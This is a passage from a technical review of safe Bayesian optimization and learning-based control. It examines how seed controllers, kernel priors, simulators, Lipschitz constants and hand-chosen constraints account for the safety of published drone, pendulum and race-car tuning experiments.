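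The test functions may also have been harsher than real machines. The best evidence for this is in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, where Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) tuned one, two or three parameters of the steering controller of a simulated car following a track. They ran each algorithm 100 times in each case. SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints, had no violations.

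Their kernel settings suggest why. If β was 2, the model allowed the track-error constraint to fall by about 13 metres over the full range of a parameter. The team's Lipschitz constant for the same constraint was 10 metres. The two numbers come from different theories but imply nearly the same limit on how fast the car's behaviour can deteriorate. The heuristic had a realistic slope built in, which the team could have checked against the simulator.

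However, when Tokmak and colleagues ran SafeOpt on simulated machines, including a lunar lander and several walking robots, it often broke the constraint if the guess for the norm was low, in some cases by crashing the lander. With a high guess, it mostly explored too little or stopped early. Violations have also occurred outside these deliberate tests. Menn and colleagues cite an earlier project that reported some violations while tuning a single parameter on a race car, and two others in which refitting the kernel during the run led to violations.

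Tokmak and colleagues also explain why a tiny change in a controller gain can turn a good score into a terrible one. Suppose the change raises the factor that multiplies a machine's error at each time step from 0.9999 to 1.0001. The error then grows without limit instead of dying away. The longer the trial, the more sharply the score changes. After 100 steps the two errors differ by only 2%, but after 100,000 steps one has almost vanished and the other has grown about 22,000-fold. Short trials therefore give the algorithm a less steep function to learn, but they may lead it to class a slowly unstable controller as safe.

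### Estimating the norm from data

Real-β-SafeOpt computes β once B is known. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) tried to obtain B during the run. A neural network trained on artificial functions proposes a value for B. To check the proposal, the algorithm generates many random functions that match the measurements up to noise, and calculates their norms. It accepts the proposal if it is at least the average of these norms plus a statistical margin. If the proposal is still too low after a set number of random functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor.

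The guarantee for B assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few samples. A machine whose function has a sharp, undiscovered drop is in that position at the start of a run. In their examples with a true norm of 1, the method required a B of at least 5.71 after 5 samples, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so it was quite cautious at the sample sizes typical of hardware. To regain some of the speed lost to this caution, the algorithm also estimates separate norms for smaller regions around the tried settings, where the function may be smoother.

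PACSBO tuned two controller gains on a Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, over 15 samples without a failure. At that stage it had a probabilistic guarantee for the RKHS norm bound B, but the proof that the whole algorithm is safe was left to later work.

Tokmak and colleagues supplied that proof in a 2025 paper. Their method sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards up to roughly 80 of the largest and uses the largest that remains, rather than an average, as its estimate. It assumes that the real function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. They tested the method on 200 artificial functions, and only two estimates were too low. However, they had built those functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the test provides little evidence that a pendulum or a drone meets the assumption. They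 concede that the assumption amounts to a prior on the unknown function and that nobody can sample from the real function's distribution.

On the same type of pendulum, the new algorithm ran 30 iterations with no unsafe trial. The theorem's guarantee for this run was weaker than its δ of 0.01 suggests, because the estimate of the norm could fail with a probability of 10%. The theorem therefore guaranteed safety with a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this figure held with 99% confidence. The guarantee also applies to only one local region at a time, whereas a run that draws trials from several regions needs the estimates to hold in all of them. The bound running on the pendulum was proved, provided that the pendulum's function resembled the random functions. The absence of unsafe trials is only slight evidence that it did.

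Another repair drops assumptions about the constraint function altogether. The algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of its bounds according to the errors it has made so far. In exchange, the user must accept a violation rate above zero, but can choose that rate. This suits systems whose safety threshold is set well short of any damage, and is much less useful for a drone that the first violation would destroy.

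### Replacing the norm with a slope

Fiedler and colleagues' own repair is their Lipschitz-only algorithm, LoSBO. In symbols, after a trial at x′ returns the score y, a new setting x enters the safe set if

y − E − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error, L is the Lipschitz constant and d is the distance between the settings. The proof is one line. The true score at x′ is at least y − E, and between x′ and x it can fall by at most L·d, so the score at x is at least h. No δ appears, and β becomes an ordinary tuning parameter.

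In the simulations, LoSBO had no violations, and almost every run started exploring. It also found slightly better settings than SafeOpt at β = 2. The comparison somewhat favored LoSBO, because it was given a Lipschitz constant only 10% above the true one, and no engineer would know the constant that precisely. No theorem guarantees that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly on some unusual functions, although they did not find one.

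Tokmak and colleagues object that L and E are unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that an engineer can't get L from trials on the machine, since those trials would already have to be safe. They rely instead on what an engineer can know about the slope beforehand, from physics, a sensitivity analysis or a good simulator.

The slope also has to be below L only where the score is above the threshold h. A continuous score must pass through h before it can fall below it, so if it falls no faster than L while it is above h, it stays safe over the distance that the rule allows, even if it drops steeply below h. An engineer who sets the threshold well short of the point where the controller becomes unstable can therefore justify a much smaller L. That choice does not lower a global norm bound, which has to cover the steep drop as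 well.

The noise bound, E, is easier to understand than the norm, but it doesn't always hold, because Gaussian noise, the standard model for sensors, has no maximum. Fiedler and colleagues also recommend doubling E in some cases, because a safe setting close to the threshold can give a reading below it, which might needlessly trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E shortens every step.

Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several constraints and carried out what they describe as its first real-world test, on an Opel Astra estate car. The car drove laps of a closed track at up to about 55 km/h while the algorithm tuned its steering controller. One constraint required the car to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. The other limited its yaw rate, the speed at which it turns about its vertical axis, to 0.2 radians per second after an artificial disturbance on the straight. They first tuned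 one parameter over 15 iterations, which improved the objective by 70%. Starting from a setting found in that run, they then tuned three parameters over 13 iterations, which improved the objective by about another 28%. The car did not violate either constraint in either experiment.

The Lipschitz constants came from expert knowledge and simulation. For the yaw-rate constraint, the team used a constant of 3 in the simulation study but 1.5 on the car. The constraint's value can never exceed 0.2, and the noise allowance in the study took up 0.1 of that, so the longest possible step was about 3% of a parameter's range with the first constant and 7% with the second. The change therefore doubled the longest step the tuning could take on the real car, though lessons from the simulator may well have justified it. The team concludes that the tuning succeeded "without strong reliance on expert knowledge",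 which is hard to reconcile with its use of expert knowledge in choosing the constants and setting the limits of the search.

A communication fault during the experiments also sent some false measurements to the algorithm. The car still stayed within both limits, and Menn and colleagues, who later recovered the correct values from the logs, describe the method as robust to the errors. But unless every false value was within E of the true one, the noise assumption failed during the run, and the proof no longer covered the trials that followed.

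## What the safe starting controller contributes

Safe exploration starts from a controller that somebody already trusts. If the robots mostly weren't using the proven bounds, that controller is the first other source of safety to examine. The 2015 quadrotor flights are a good test case because Berkenkamp and colleagues left real hazards in the search range and published most of their settings.

### The first quadrotor flights

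Much of the drone's flying was safe before any tuning began. Separate controllers handled the other directions and the heading, the manufacturer's onboard controller turned each desired tilt into motor commands, and an overhead camera system tracked the drone's motion.

The seed, (−0.4, −0.4), lay between lower gains that made the drone unstable and positive gains that were certain to crash it. Negative gains steer the drone towards its target, whereas a positive k₁ tilts it away and a positive k₂ adds to its speed instead of damping it. More than a quarter of the 10,000 pairs on the grid had at least one positive gain, but the nearest of these pairs was eight lengthscales from the seed.

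The safety threshold also came from the seed. The team wanted to reject any gains that made the drone fly more than about 5% worse than the seed, reasoning that an unstable drone would score far worse than that over five seconds. (Taken literally, their printed formula puts the seed itself below the threshold because it counts costs as negative numbers, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) Accepted gains therefore had to make the drone fly almost as well as a controller already known to be stable.

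None of the 30 flights fell below the threshold. The first few used gains very close to the seed, the next ones tried more widely spaced gains to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones concentrated on the best gains.

The published settings do not fully explain how the search moved beyond the seed. The 2015 paper sets the prior standard deviation at 5% of the starting controller's cost and the noise standard deviation at 10%. That places the seed one prior standard deviation above the threshold, with noise twice as large as the prior spread. After one accurate measurement, the seed's lower bound would be 0.2 − 2 × 0.89, or about 1.6 prior standard deviations below the threshold. The drone would have to fly the seed 20 times before the model classed it as safe, which is inconsistent with a run that explored the whole safe region in 30 flights.

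In their 2021 extension, Berkenkamp and colleagues apply the same percentages to the seed's margin above the threshold, a number 20 times smaller. The seed is then 20 prior standard deviations above the threshold, and a single reading certifies gains up to about 0.05 away. This version is more plausible, partly because the paper explicitly contrasts it with the more cautious scaling of the team's next experiment. The seed was no better on this account, since its margin was still 5% of its cost. The longer steps were possible because the assumed prior spread was only 0.25% of that cost. The smaller spread also means that a valid β must cover a norm 20 times larger. The workshop version of the paper also describes a different β, with a bound of three standard deviations instead of the full paper's two.

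### What depends on the seed

Before the first flight, no setting's lower bound was above the threshold. Every later judgement that a setting was safe depended on the seed's measured score, through a chain of trials that began next to the seed. The margin by which that score exceeded the threshold limited the size of the first steps.

Berkenkamp and colleagues keep the seed in the safe set whatever later readings show, so the algorithm can keep trying it even if the engineer was wrong to think it safe. *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2024) shows that settings can become unsafe over time, for example through wear, so even a correctly chosen seed may not stay safe.

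The choice of seed also determines which settings the search can ever reach. The theorem builds the reachable region by applying one rule over and over. A setting a joins the region if some setting a′ already in it satisfies

g(a′) − ε − L·‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

where g is the score above the threshold, ε is the accuracy to which the algorithm learns that score, and L is the Lipschitz constant. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, a setting that scores 0.5 extends the region by 0.04, one that scores 0.2 extends it by 0.01, and one that scores 0.1 doesn't extend it at all. The search therefore slows down as it nears the threshold, and it can't cross a wide strip of settings that score below 0.1, even though those settings may be safe.

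Two teams that start from different seeds on the same machine can therefore finish with different "best" controllers, and the theorem holds for both. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes this dependence and avoids it by requiring the engineer to supply more safe settings at the start, enough to determine the constraint. If the constraint is linear, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *GoSafe* (2021) and its successor GoSafeOpt instead look for separate safe regions by trying settings outside the safe set.

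A search can avoid violations simply by staying near a good seed. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which is about tuning mobile networks, warns that a search with a poorly defined starting set and conservative settings may never get beyond that set. The search settings can matter even when the starting set is the same. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023), one choice of settings produced a final safe set that covered a third of the search space, while another left it clustered around the same starting set. An absence of violations would be much weaker evidence of safe exploration in the second case. The drone's flights did spread across the safe region, so staying near the seed cannot fully explain the absence of violations in that experiment.

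However, the drone's seed would have restrained even an algorithm with no safety rule. Ordinary Bayesian optimization picks the setting with the highest upper bound, and a seed that scores above the prior mean raises the upper bounds around it. If that algorithm had received the seed's score as its first data point, it would next have tried either the seed again or a pair of gains about 0.05 away, depending on which account of the scaling is right. It would have gone to the unstable corner, as Berkenkamp and colleagues predicted, only if it ignored the seed's score or chose by uncertainty alone. Their comparison is therefore weaker evidence for the value of SafeOpt's lower bound than it looks, although ordinary Bayesian optimization has no rule to keep its later trials close to the seed.

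### Where seeds come from

Teams can get a seed from a simulator, domain knowledge, manual tuning or an earlier run. The Opel Astra team used an earlier run for its second experiment.

Berkenkamp and colleagues reused results in a similar way when they taught the drone to fly in circles. They first tuned the controller at 1 metre per second. Then they added speed to the model as an extra input and repeatedly raised the speed to the highest value at which the model predicted that some controller gains were safe. They reached 1.8 metres per second without finding a new seed by hand for each speed, although the first seed still had to come from somewhere else.

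The count of failures starts with the algorithm's run, so it would not include a crash during earlier manual tuning to find that first seed. Berkenkamp and colleagues do not say how they found (−0.4, −0.4) or how they knew that lower gains were unstable. A simulation or a rough calculation could have told them both without any risk. If they learned about the instability by flying, there were unstable flights before the 30 they reported.

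The safe starting controller's contribution matters most when a paper claims that safe learning can replace manual tuning. If an engineer has already found by trial and error where the machine becomes unstable, the algorithm has taken over only the later, less dangerous part of the tuning.

### A whole policy in place of the seed

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the starting controller a much larger role. They begin with a conservative policy, a rule that chooses an action in every state the robot may be in, and keep it available throughout learning. Their algorithm, SOOPER, trains a second, more ambitious policy and decides at every time step which of the two should act:

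1. The new policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm adds up the cost of unsafe behaviour so far in the episode.
3. It predicts the further cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the conservative policy. It adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty to this prediction.
4. If the total is below a fixed safety budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the conservative policy acts.

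For example, suppose the budget is 10, the robot has already used 4, the predicted further cost is 5 and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total is 11, so the conservative policy acts. If more data later cut the penalty to 0.5, the total is 9.5 and the new policy can go ahead. (The real calculation also gives less weight to costs further in the future.)

The new policy trains inside a learned model of the robot. Whenever the conservative policy would take over, the episode ends and the new policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have earned from then on. Training therefore favours behaviour that avoids a takeover, provided it earns more than that estimate.

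The theorem requires much more of the conservative policy than SafeOpt requires of a seed, which only has to be safe for one task from one starting position. The conservative policy must stay within the budget under every model of the robot that the initial knowledge allows, and from every state its expected cost on the real robot must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. It would therefore have to cope even if the new policy handed over control while the robot was moving fast towards an obstacle. The theorem also assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. In practice, SOOPER uses an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty, so the theorem applies to the experiments only if that disagreement reliably indicates the model's errors.

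On hardware, Wendl and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times per second, with delays in the actuators and the motion-capture measurements. The conservative policy came from a physics simulator. Over five runs, the car learned to earn about twice that policy's reward while satisfying the safety constraint throughout.

In a second experiment, the team built the conservative policy from 25,000 time steps (about ten minutes) of recorded real driving, and the car again improved while staying within the constraint. The policy from the simulator drove the car during the recording, so the new starting policy depended on an earlier safe one.

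"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than in the drone experiment. The constraint limits the expected total cost of an episode, and the cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a few low-speed collisions could stay within the limit. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states as future work.

The conservative policy's contribution to the car's safety depends partly on how often it took over. Wendl and colleagues found that takeovers became less frequent during training in simulated tasks, but they do not report the number for the real car. If the conservative policy drove most of the early episodes, it was largely responsible for their safety. If it rarely took over, the new policy was staying within the budget on its own, perhaps because it had learned in the model to avoid takeovers.

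SOOPER can cope with a conservative policy that is slow, but not with one that is unsafe. In a simulated navigation task, it started from three conservative policies that differed in caution and initial performance, and it reached near-optimal performance from each without breaking the constraint. The constraint also held in simulation when noise disturbed the robot's actions by up to a quarter of their maximum size, although the conservative policies had been trained without that noise. But all of these policies were safe to begin with. If the conservative policy's own predicted cost exceeds the budget from the start, the rule will generally select that policy anyway, because the algorithm has no other fallback.

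In another simulation, the team made a navigation goal smaller and harder to find, and started the new policy from one trained on the larger goal. They compared two fallbacks, that same trained policy and a simple rule that braked the robot. Both kept the robot within the constraint, but it learned more slowly with the braking rule. In that task, the trained policy was useful as a fallback mainly because it helped the robot learn.

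### Experiments that vary the seed

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) tested the seed's influence most directly, although only in simulation, in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* They ran several algorithms on two artificial functions of two parameters, with 20 runs of 100 trials in each condition. The algorithms included the original SafeOpt, which uses a Lipschitz constant, and the drone team's version, which uses only the confidence bounds. All of the Gaussian-process methods used β = 2.

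The first function was a single smooth hill on a square search area 10 units wide. Only the top 5% of that area was safe, a disc with a radius of about 1.26. Kim and colleagues drew either 2 or 10 seeds at random from this disc. All but one of the Gaussian-process methods made fewer unsafe trials with 10 seeds than with 2. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the better model that the extra data allowed.

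The seeds' location mattered more on the second function, which had four hills. No algorithm reached the highest hill when all the seeds were on a hill surrounded by unsafe settings. When the seeds were on a hill connected to the highest one by safe settings, one algorithm found better settings but made many unsafe trials. The drone team's version of SafeOpt made no unsafe trials on this function and quickly settled on a nearby peak.

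These tests changed the number and position of the seeds, but they did not separately change how far each seed was above the threshold. They therefore leave the effect of that margin on violations largely untested, even though the margin matters a great deal in the algebra of the first step. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) also varied the starting points. For each method that kept to a safe set, it found no violations in five trials, while methods without a strict safe set could evaluate unsafe points. Five trials are too few to rule out an effect of the seed, but this result suggests that the search rule mattered more than the seed did.

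### A safe start does not make the next trial safe

A safe seed can't by itself explain why later trials were safe, because it only makes the first one safe. However well the seed scores, a controller right beside it could still crash. Fiedler and colleagues point out more generally that no algorithm can guarantee safe trials without further assumptions about the unknown function. Some assumption has to relate the seed's score to those of nearby controllers, whether it comes from a kernel, a Lipschitz constant or an engineer's knowledge that the machine behaves smoothly.

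The simulations by Kim and colleagues show this gap in practice, because every algorithm started from the same 20 sets of safe seeds. On the function with one hill, the drone team's version of SafeOpt still made unsafe trials. When runs ended at the first unsafe trial, only the two algorithms that used a Lipschitz constant still reached the top efficiently. Their constant came from the true function, which an engineer would not know. On the function with four hills, a constant obtained this way made them so cautious that they hardly improved on their seeds, because the steepest slopes were at the edges of the search area, far from the safe regions.

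Wendl and colleagues found something similar with whole policies. In simulation, they started SOOPER and three other learning methods from the same conservative policy. SOOPER stayed within the safety budget in every task, but the others did not always. Two of the three were standard methods that use the policy only as a starting point and have no safety guarantee during learning, so they could lose its safe behaviour as soon as they began to change it.

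## What kernels, simulators and physics models contribute

The knowledge used to infer which points near a safe seed are also safe can come from several sources. An expert can build it into the kernel, a simulator or an earlier task can supply data, or equations of motion can predict most of the machine's behaviour, leaving the Gaussian process to learn only the error. Each of these could make a run safer without a safety theorem, and a sceptic might conclude that a good enough prior makes the theorem's guarantee redundant.

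### Kernel settings chosen by an expert

In most statistical work, people fit a kernel's settings to the data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the settings that make the observed data most probable. Berkenkamp and colleagues refused to do this during a safe search, and two trials are enough to show why. Suppose the first two trials are close together and return the same score y, as often happens next to a safe seed. Measure y from the prior mean in prior standard deviations, and let λ be the noise variance and k the kernel value between the two settings. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

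−y²/(1 + λ + k) − ½ ln((1 + λ)² − k²)

Both terms rise with k, so the best fit is k = 1, an infinitely long lengthscale. The model then predicts the seed's score, with the same uncertainty, at every setting on the grid. If the seed passes the safety test, every other setting does too, including any that would crash the drone. More varied data would correct the mistake, but a safe search collects its first data in a small, harmless region, where the scores vary least.

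An expert can also misjudge the lengthscale and set it too long. For a seed one prior standard deviation above the threshold, with β = 2 and a squared-exponential kernel, the true lengthscale of 0.05 allows a first step of at most 0.024. If the expert enters 0.2 instead, the first step can be 0.094. That is nearly two true lengthscales from the seed, where the real correlation with the seed's score is only 0.17.

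Shorter lengthscales require more trials. Halving the lengthscale halves the first step and quadruples the number of lengthscale-sized patches in a two-parameter search range. With six parameters, the number rises 64-fold. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the same dilemma and add that tuning the kernel by trial and error is itself a problem when the machine has to stay safe.

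A shorter lengthscale can also raise the RKHS norm bound that the theorem needs, but for the usual kernels, dividing the lengthscale by c for each of d parameters multiplies the norm by at most c^(d/2). Halving both of the drone's lengthscales could therefore at most double it. Lengthening the lengthscales can increase the norm without any such limit, and this asymmetry is the best mathematical reason for guessing a short lengthscale.

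The second drone experiment used a particularly cautious kernel. The drone made the same one-metre move, but this time the algorithm tuned the time constant and damping ratio of a nonlinear controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues expected this controller's performance to vary less smoothly than the first's, which they thought would be roughly quadratic. They kept the lengthscales at 0.05 and set the prior standard deviation to 20% of the starting controller's cost. On the more plausible reading of the first run's settings, this standard deviation was 80 times the one used in that run. They later judged these settings conservative for the real drone.

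Even so, this controller crashed when tracking error was the only constraint. Its score dropped abruptly, and a smooth Gaussian process model does not allow for such a drop, although a short lengthscale helps it allow for steep changes. The team then added a limit on the drone's rotation rate, with a lengthscale of 0.2, and the search stopped before it broke either constraint. The rotation rate presumably rises gradually as a controller becomes more aggressive, so a smooth model suits it better. The flights don't isolate the cautious kernel's contribution, because the team also changed the controller and the constraint.

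### Priors from a simulator

Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that even an inaccurate model of the drone could have improved their prior, and they expected it to speed up the search. Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, tested that idea on hardware. They treated a controller's real cost as its simulated cost plus an error, and gave each part its own kernel:

k = k_sim(θ, θ′) + δδ′·k_err(θ, θ′)

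Here θ is the controller's settings, and δ is 1 for a trial on the machine and 0 for a simulated one, so the error kernel applies only between two trials on the machine. Until the machine runs, no number of simulations changes the uncertainty about the simulator's error.

Marco and colleagues searched for the best controller for a cart that balances a pole by driving back and forth. A balancing test took 30 seconds on the cart and 1 second in the manufacturer's simulator. At each step the algorithm chose the test, real or simulated, with the most expected information per second about which controller was best. They ran ten searches with the simulator available and ten with the same method but no simulator.

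| | With the simulator | Real trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials per run, average | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Simulated trials per run, average | 11.9 | 0 |
| Runs whose final controller balanced the pole | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The final controllers' average cost-function value was also 33% lower with the simulator. The simulator saved only 0.8 of a real trial, so the more important gain is that every run with it ended with a working controller.

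The comparison understates what physics contributed, because both versions relied on it. The algorithm tuned only two numbers, and a standard design method, the linear quadratic regulator, used a linear model of the cart to turn them into the controller's four gains. The trial counts also leave out some preparation. Marco and colleagues chose the kernel settings after initial experiments, and based the fixed penalty for an unstable controller on the worst stable one they had seen in earlier tests.

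Nothing in the method ruled out unstable trials. When a controller exceeded the limits on the cart's motion or motor voltage, the system recorded the penalty and handed control back to a nominal controller. The simulator was good at identifying promising controllers, but the published settings suggest that it could not have certified one as safe. The model initially predicted a real cost of 0.06 for every controller, the penalty for instability, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The simulated part of the model contributed a standard deviation of only 0.004, and the error part contributed 0.0196 (independent standard deviations combine as squares). If a simulation returned a good cost of 0.02, the prediction for the real cart would fall from 0.06 to 0.04, but the standard deviation would fall only from 0.02 to 0.0196. A safe search with β = 2 and a cost limit of 0.06 would add two standard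 deviations to the prediction, get 0.079, and reject the controller until it had real trials nearby.

A simulator that engineers trust more could narrow the prior uncertainty further. If the correlation between simulated and real cost is ρ, a noiseless simulation leaves √(1 − ρ²) of the prior standard deviation. That is 98% for the cart, where ρ was 0.2, but 44% at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. But ρ is hard to know. Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2024), in *Towards safe multi-task Bayesian optimization*, add simplified physical models to the search and let the algorithm learn how similar they are to reality as it runs. This carries the same risk as fitting a kernel during the search. If a few early trials near the seed happen to agree with the simulator, the fitted correlation can be too high, and mistaking a ρ of 0.9 for 0.99 narrows the confidence band threefold.

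### Priors learned from earlier tasks

Data from earlier tuning sessions on the same robot can replace the simulator. The method of Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues learns a Gaussian process prior from several of these data sets and passes it to an existing safe search algorithm. It assumes that the earlier tasks are representative of the new one, for example because all are independent draws from the same random process. Tokmak and colleagues made a similar assumption about their random functions when they estimated the norm.

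A prior learned from few earlier tasks can easily be too confident. In *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021) found existing methods "often being grossly overconfident" when data were scarce. Their remedy, F-PACOH, trains neural networks to produce the prior mean and kernel but pulls both towards a plain Gaussian process, so the prior reverts to that process where the earlier data are uninformative. Somebody still has to choose the plain process's lengthscale and variance. In the 2022 paper, Rothfuss and colleagues choose these from the earlier data too, scoring each choice on calibration (whether the confidence bands contain as many measurements as they should) and sharpness (how narrow the bands are).

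They tested the method on benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, and report that the learned priors made searches converge faster while maintaining safety. As with the cart, the better prior mainly improved efficiency.

Rothfuss and colleagues suggest that the earlier data could come from previous safe searches, which avoid settings they cannot certify and so record few failures or none. Confidence bands can be perfectly calibrated on those data and still miss a sudden drop just beyond the settings tested. The first search in the series also had no learned prior, so its safety depended on a kernel set by hand.

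### Race cars with a learned correction

Race cars have the best-known hardware experiments in which a Gaussian process learns only the error of a physics model. They use model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the car, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. The model has the form

next state = f(x, u) + B(g(x, u) + w)

where x is the car's state and u the steering and motor commands. The function f comes from equations of motion and a tyre model, g is the error that the Gaussian process learns, and w is noise. The matrix B applies the correction only to the car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning, because position and heading follow from those by geometry. Each training point is the difference between what the car did and what f predicted. Far from the data, the controller is back to using the physics, with a wide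 margin for error.

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, drove remote-controlled race cars this way and reported better performance and better safety than with a nominal controller. To run the controller on the cars, they approximated how uncertainty spreads along the planned path and made further approximations to save computing time. A simulation study from the same year, Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, sets out such steps in detail for a controller that replans every 30 milliseconds:

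| The exact problem | What the controller computes instead |
|---|---|
| The distribution of the car's future state, which is generally not Gaussian after the first predicted step | A Gaussian at every step, with its mean and variance from a first-order Taylor expansion |
| A Gaussian process that uses all the data | A sparse version that summarizes the data at a few points near the planned path |
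| The probability that the car stays on the track | A narrower track for the mean path |
| The nearest point on the track's centre line | An estimate of that point, which the planner adjusts along with the commands |

In the narrower track, the mean path has to stay within r − √(χ²(p)·v) of the centre line, where r is half the track's full width, v is the largest variance of the car's position in any direction, and χ²(p) is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. For p = 95%, the square root of that quantile is 2.45, so if the position has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the mean path must keep about 12 centimetres from the edge.

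The factor 2.45 plays the same role as β but contains no norm bound. It assumes that the Gaussian process's variance is correct, and the 95% applies to each predicted step separately. The controller plans 2,000 times a minute, so even an exact 95% per step would give no useful assurance about a whole lap. The formula is still useful because it keeps the car further from the edge wherever the model is uncertain.

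Kabzan and colleagues later applied the approach to a full-size driverless race car built by the AMZ team. Their controller kept only 300 data points, choosing the most informative as new ones arrived. As the model improved, lap times fell by 10%, and the car stayed safe.

Other race-car experiments suggest that the Gaussian process was not essential. *Contextual Tuning of Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (2021) used remote-controlled cars, with a controller running 35 times a second, to compare the physics model alone with two learned corrections, a Gaussian process and a linear model with only two parameters per dimension. Both corrections greatly improved the predictions. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also used a linear correction, fitted locally, on one-tenth-scale cars and on a full-size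 Indy Autonomous Challenge car at a road course in Indiana. The cars worked up gradually to the limit of their handling. Because the correction was linear, no theorem about Gaussian processes could have applied to those runs, and the physics model and the gradual approach to the limit are the more likely reasons that they went well.

Teams differ in how much physics they build into their models. *BayesRace* (2020) uses a simple vehicle model with only three parameters, all easy to measure, and models the rest with Gaussian processes. This saves engineering effort but makes safety depend more on the learned part. *MAP2* (2026) also pairs predictive control with a Gaussian process correction for racing.

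### What current theory assumes about the model

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, prove much more than the race-car papers attempted to. Their algorithm learns a machine's dynamics in a single run without resets. With probability at least 1 − δ, it keeps the machine within its limits at all times and reaches near-optimal performance in finite time. Each plan includes a way back to a known safe region that works under every model still consistent with the data, though the machine rarely has to use it.

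In return, the engineer has to supply a great deal:

- a norm bound for every component of the dynamics, along with the right kernels
- a maximum size for the noise
- a region of safe states, and a controller that keeps the machine inside it under every plausible model
- the ability to steer between any two states in that region within a fixed time
- for the result on performance, a model that is already accurate inside the region

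The safe seed is now a whole region of behaviour that the engineer understands before learning starts. A good physics model is the natural way to find this region, and Prajapat and colleagues suggest computing it from sampled models of the machine.

The method has been tested only in simulation, on a pendulum, a drone and a car, and not on hardware. The simulations also departed from the proof. The theorem covers every plausible model, but the planner considered only 50 sampled models for the pendulum and 15 each for the drone and car. Using a finite sample requires tighter constraints, but the researchers did not tighten them and instead chose the number of samples so that the constraints held. They also fitted the pendulum's kernel by maximum likelihood. They replaced a general kernel with 21 features for the drone and nine for the car, and the algorithm learned the features' weights. They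 observed no violations with the drone or the car.

One version of the pendulum simulation planned with the 27 initial data points and did no further learning. Because its model was uncertain, it avoided high speeds to stay safe and strayed far from the best path. The version that kept learning gradually got closer to that path. Cautious planning with a weak prior was enough to keep the pendulum slow, and learning mostly improved its performance.

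### Whether a good prior makes the guarantee redundant

The case for redundancy draws on the race cars, which drove safely at high speed with approximate probabilities or with no Gaussian process at all. The case could also extend to simulators. If a simulator were accurate enough, engineers could do all the tuning in it and use the real machine only to confirm the result.

The usual reply is that a prior does not choose the next trial, and the cart-pole experiment supports this. Its model treated every untried controller as unstable until there was evidence otherwise, which is about as pessimistic as a prior can be. But the search rule chose trials only for the information they would provide, and four of the ten runs without a simulator ended by testing a final controller that could not balance the pole. A safe search with the same model could have started from the nominal controller and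 admitted only settings whose upper bound on predicted cost stayed below 0.06. It might have learned more slowly, but the cost limit would have provided a basis for rejecting the unstable controllers.

That reply justifies having a safety rule but not yet the theorem, because any lower-bound rule would provide some of the same protection. The theorem specifies how large β must be for a given prior. Suppose a function has a norm of 10, and a physics model predicts it with a remaining error of norm 1. For a 1% failure probability, with the noise scale set correctly, the smallest valid β before any measurement falls from about 13 to about 4. A team that used 4 as a rule of thumb would be far short of the requirement without the physics model but close to it with one. A better prior therefore brings ordinary practice closer to the guarantee, and the two are less opposed than the redundancy argument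 implies. However, someone still has to justify the error norm of 1, and measurements alone cannot do that.

A prior can also be so good that β hardly matters. If a physics model is enough to certify every setting worth trying, the safety rule rejects nothing useful and the theorem has no practical effect on the run. The drone and race-car teams had no such prior, since they lacked an accurate model of the drone's onboard controller or of the cars' tyres near the limit of grip. The cart-pole experiment does not measure how much the rule adds in such cases. Marco and colleagues changed the prior but kept the same search rule, so their results show the value of a simulator but not of a safety guarantee.

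## What hand-chosen constraints and margins contribute

A Gaussian process prior describes how a machine's measurements change from one setting to the next, but someone still has to decide which measurements to limit and at what value. The second drone experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues is the clearest evidence of how much this choice matters. The drone crashed under the nonlinear controller when tracking error was the only constraint, but not after they added a limit on rotation rate.

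### Safety defined by tracking error

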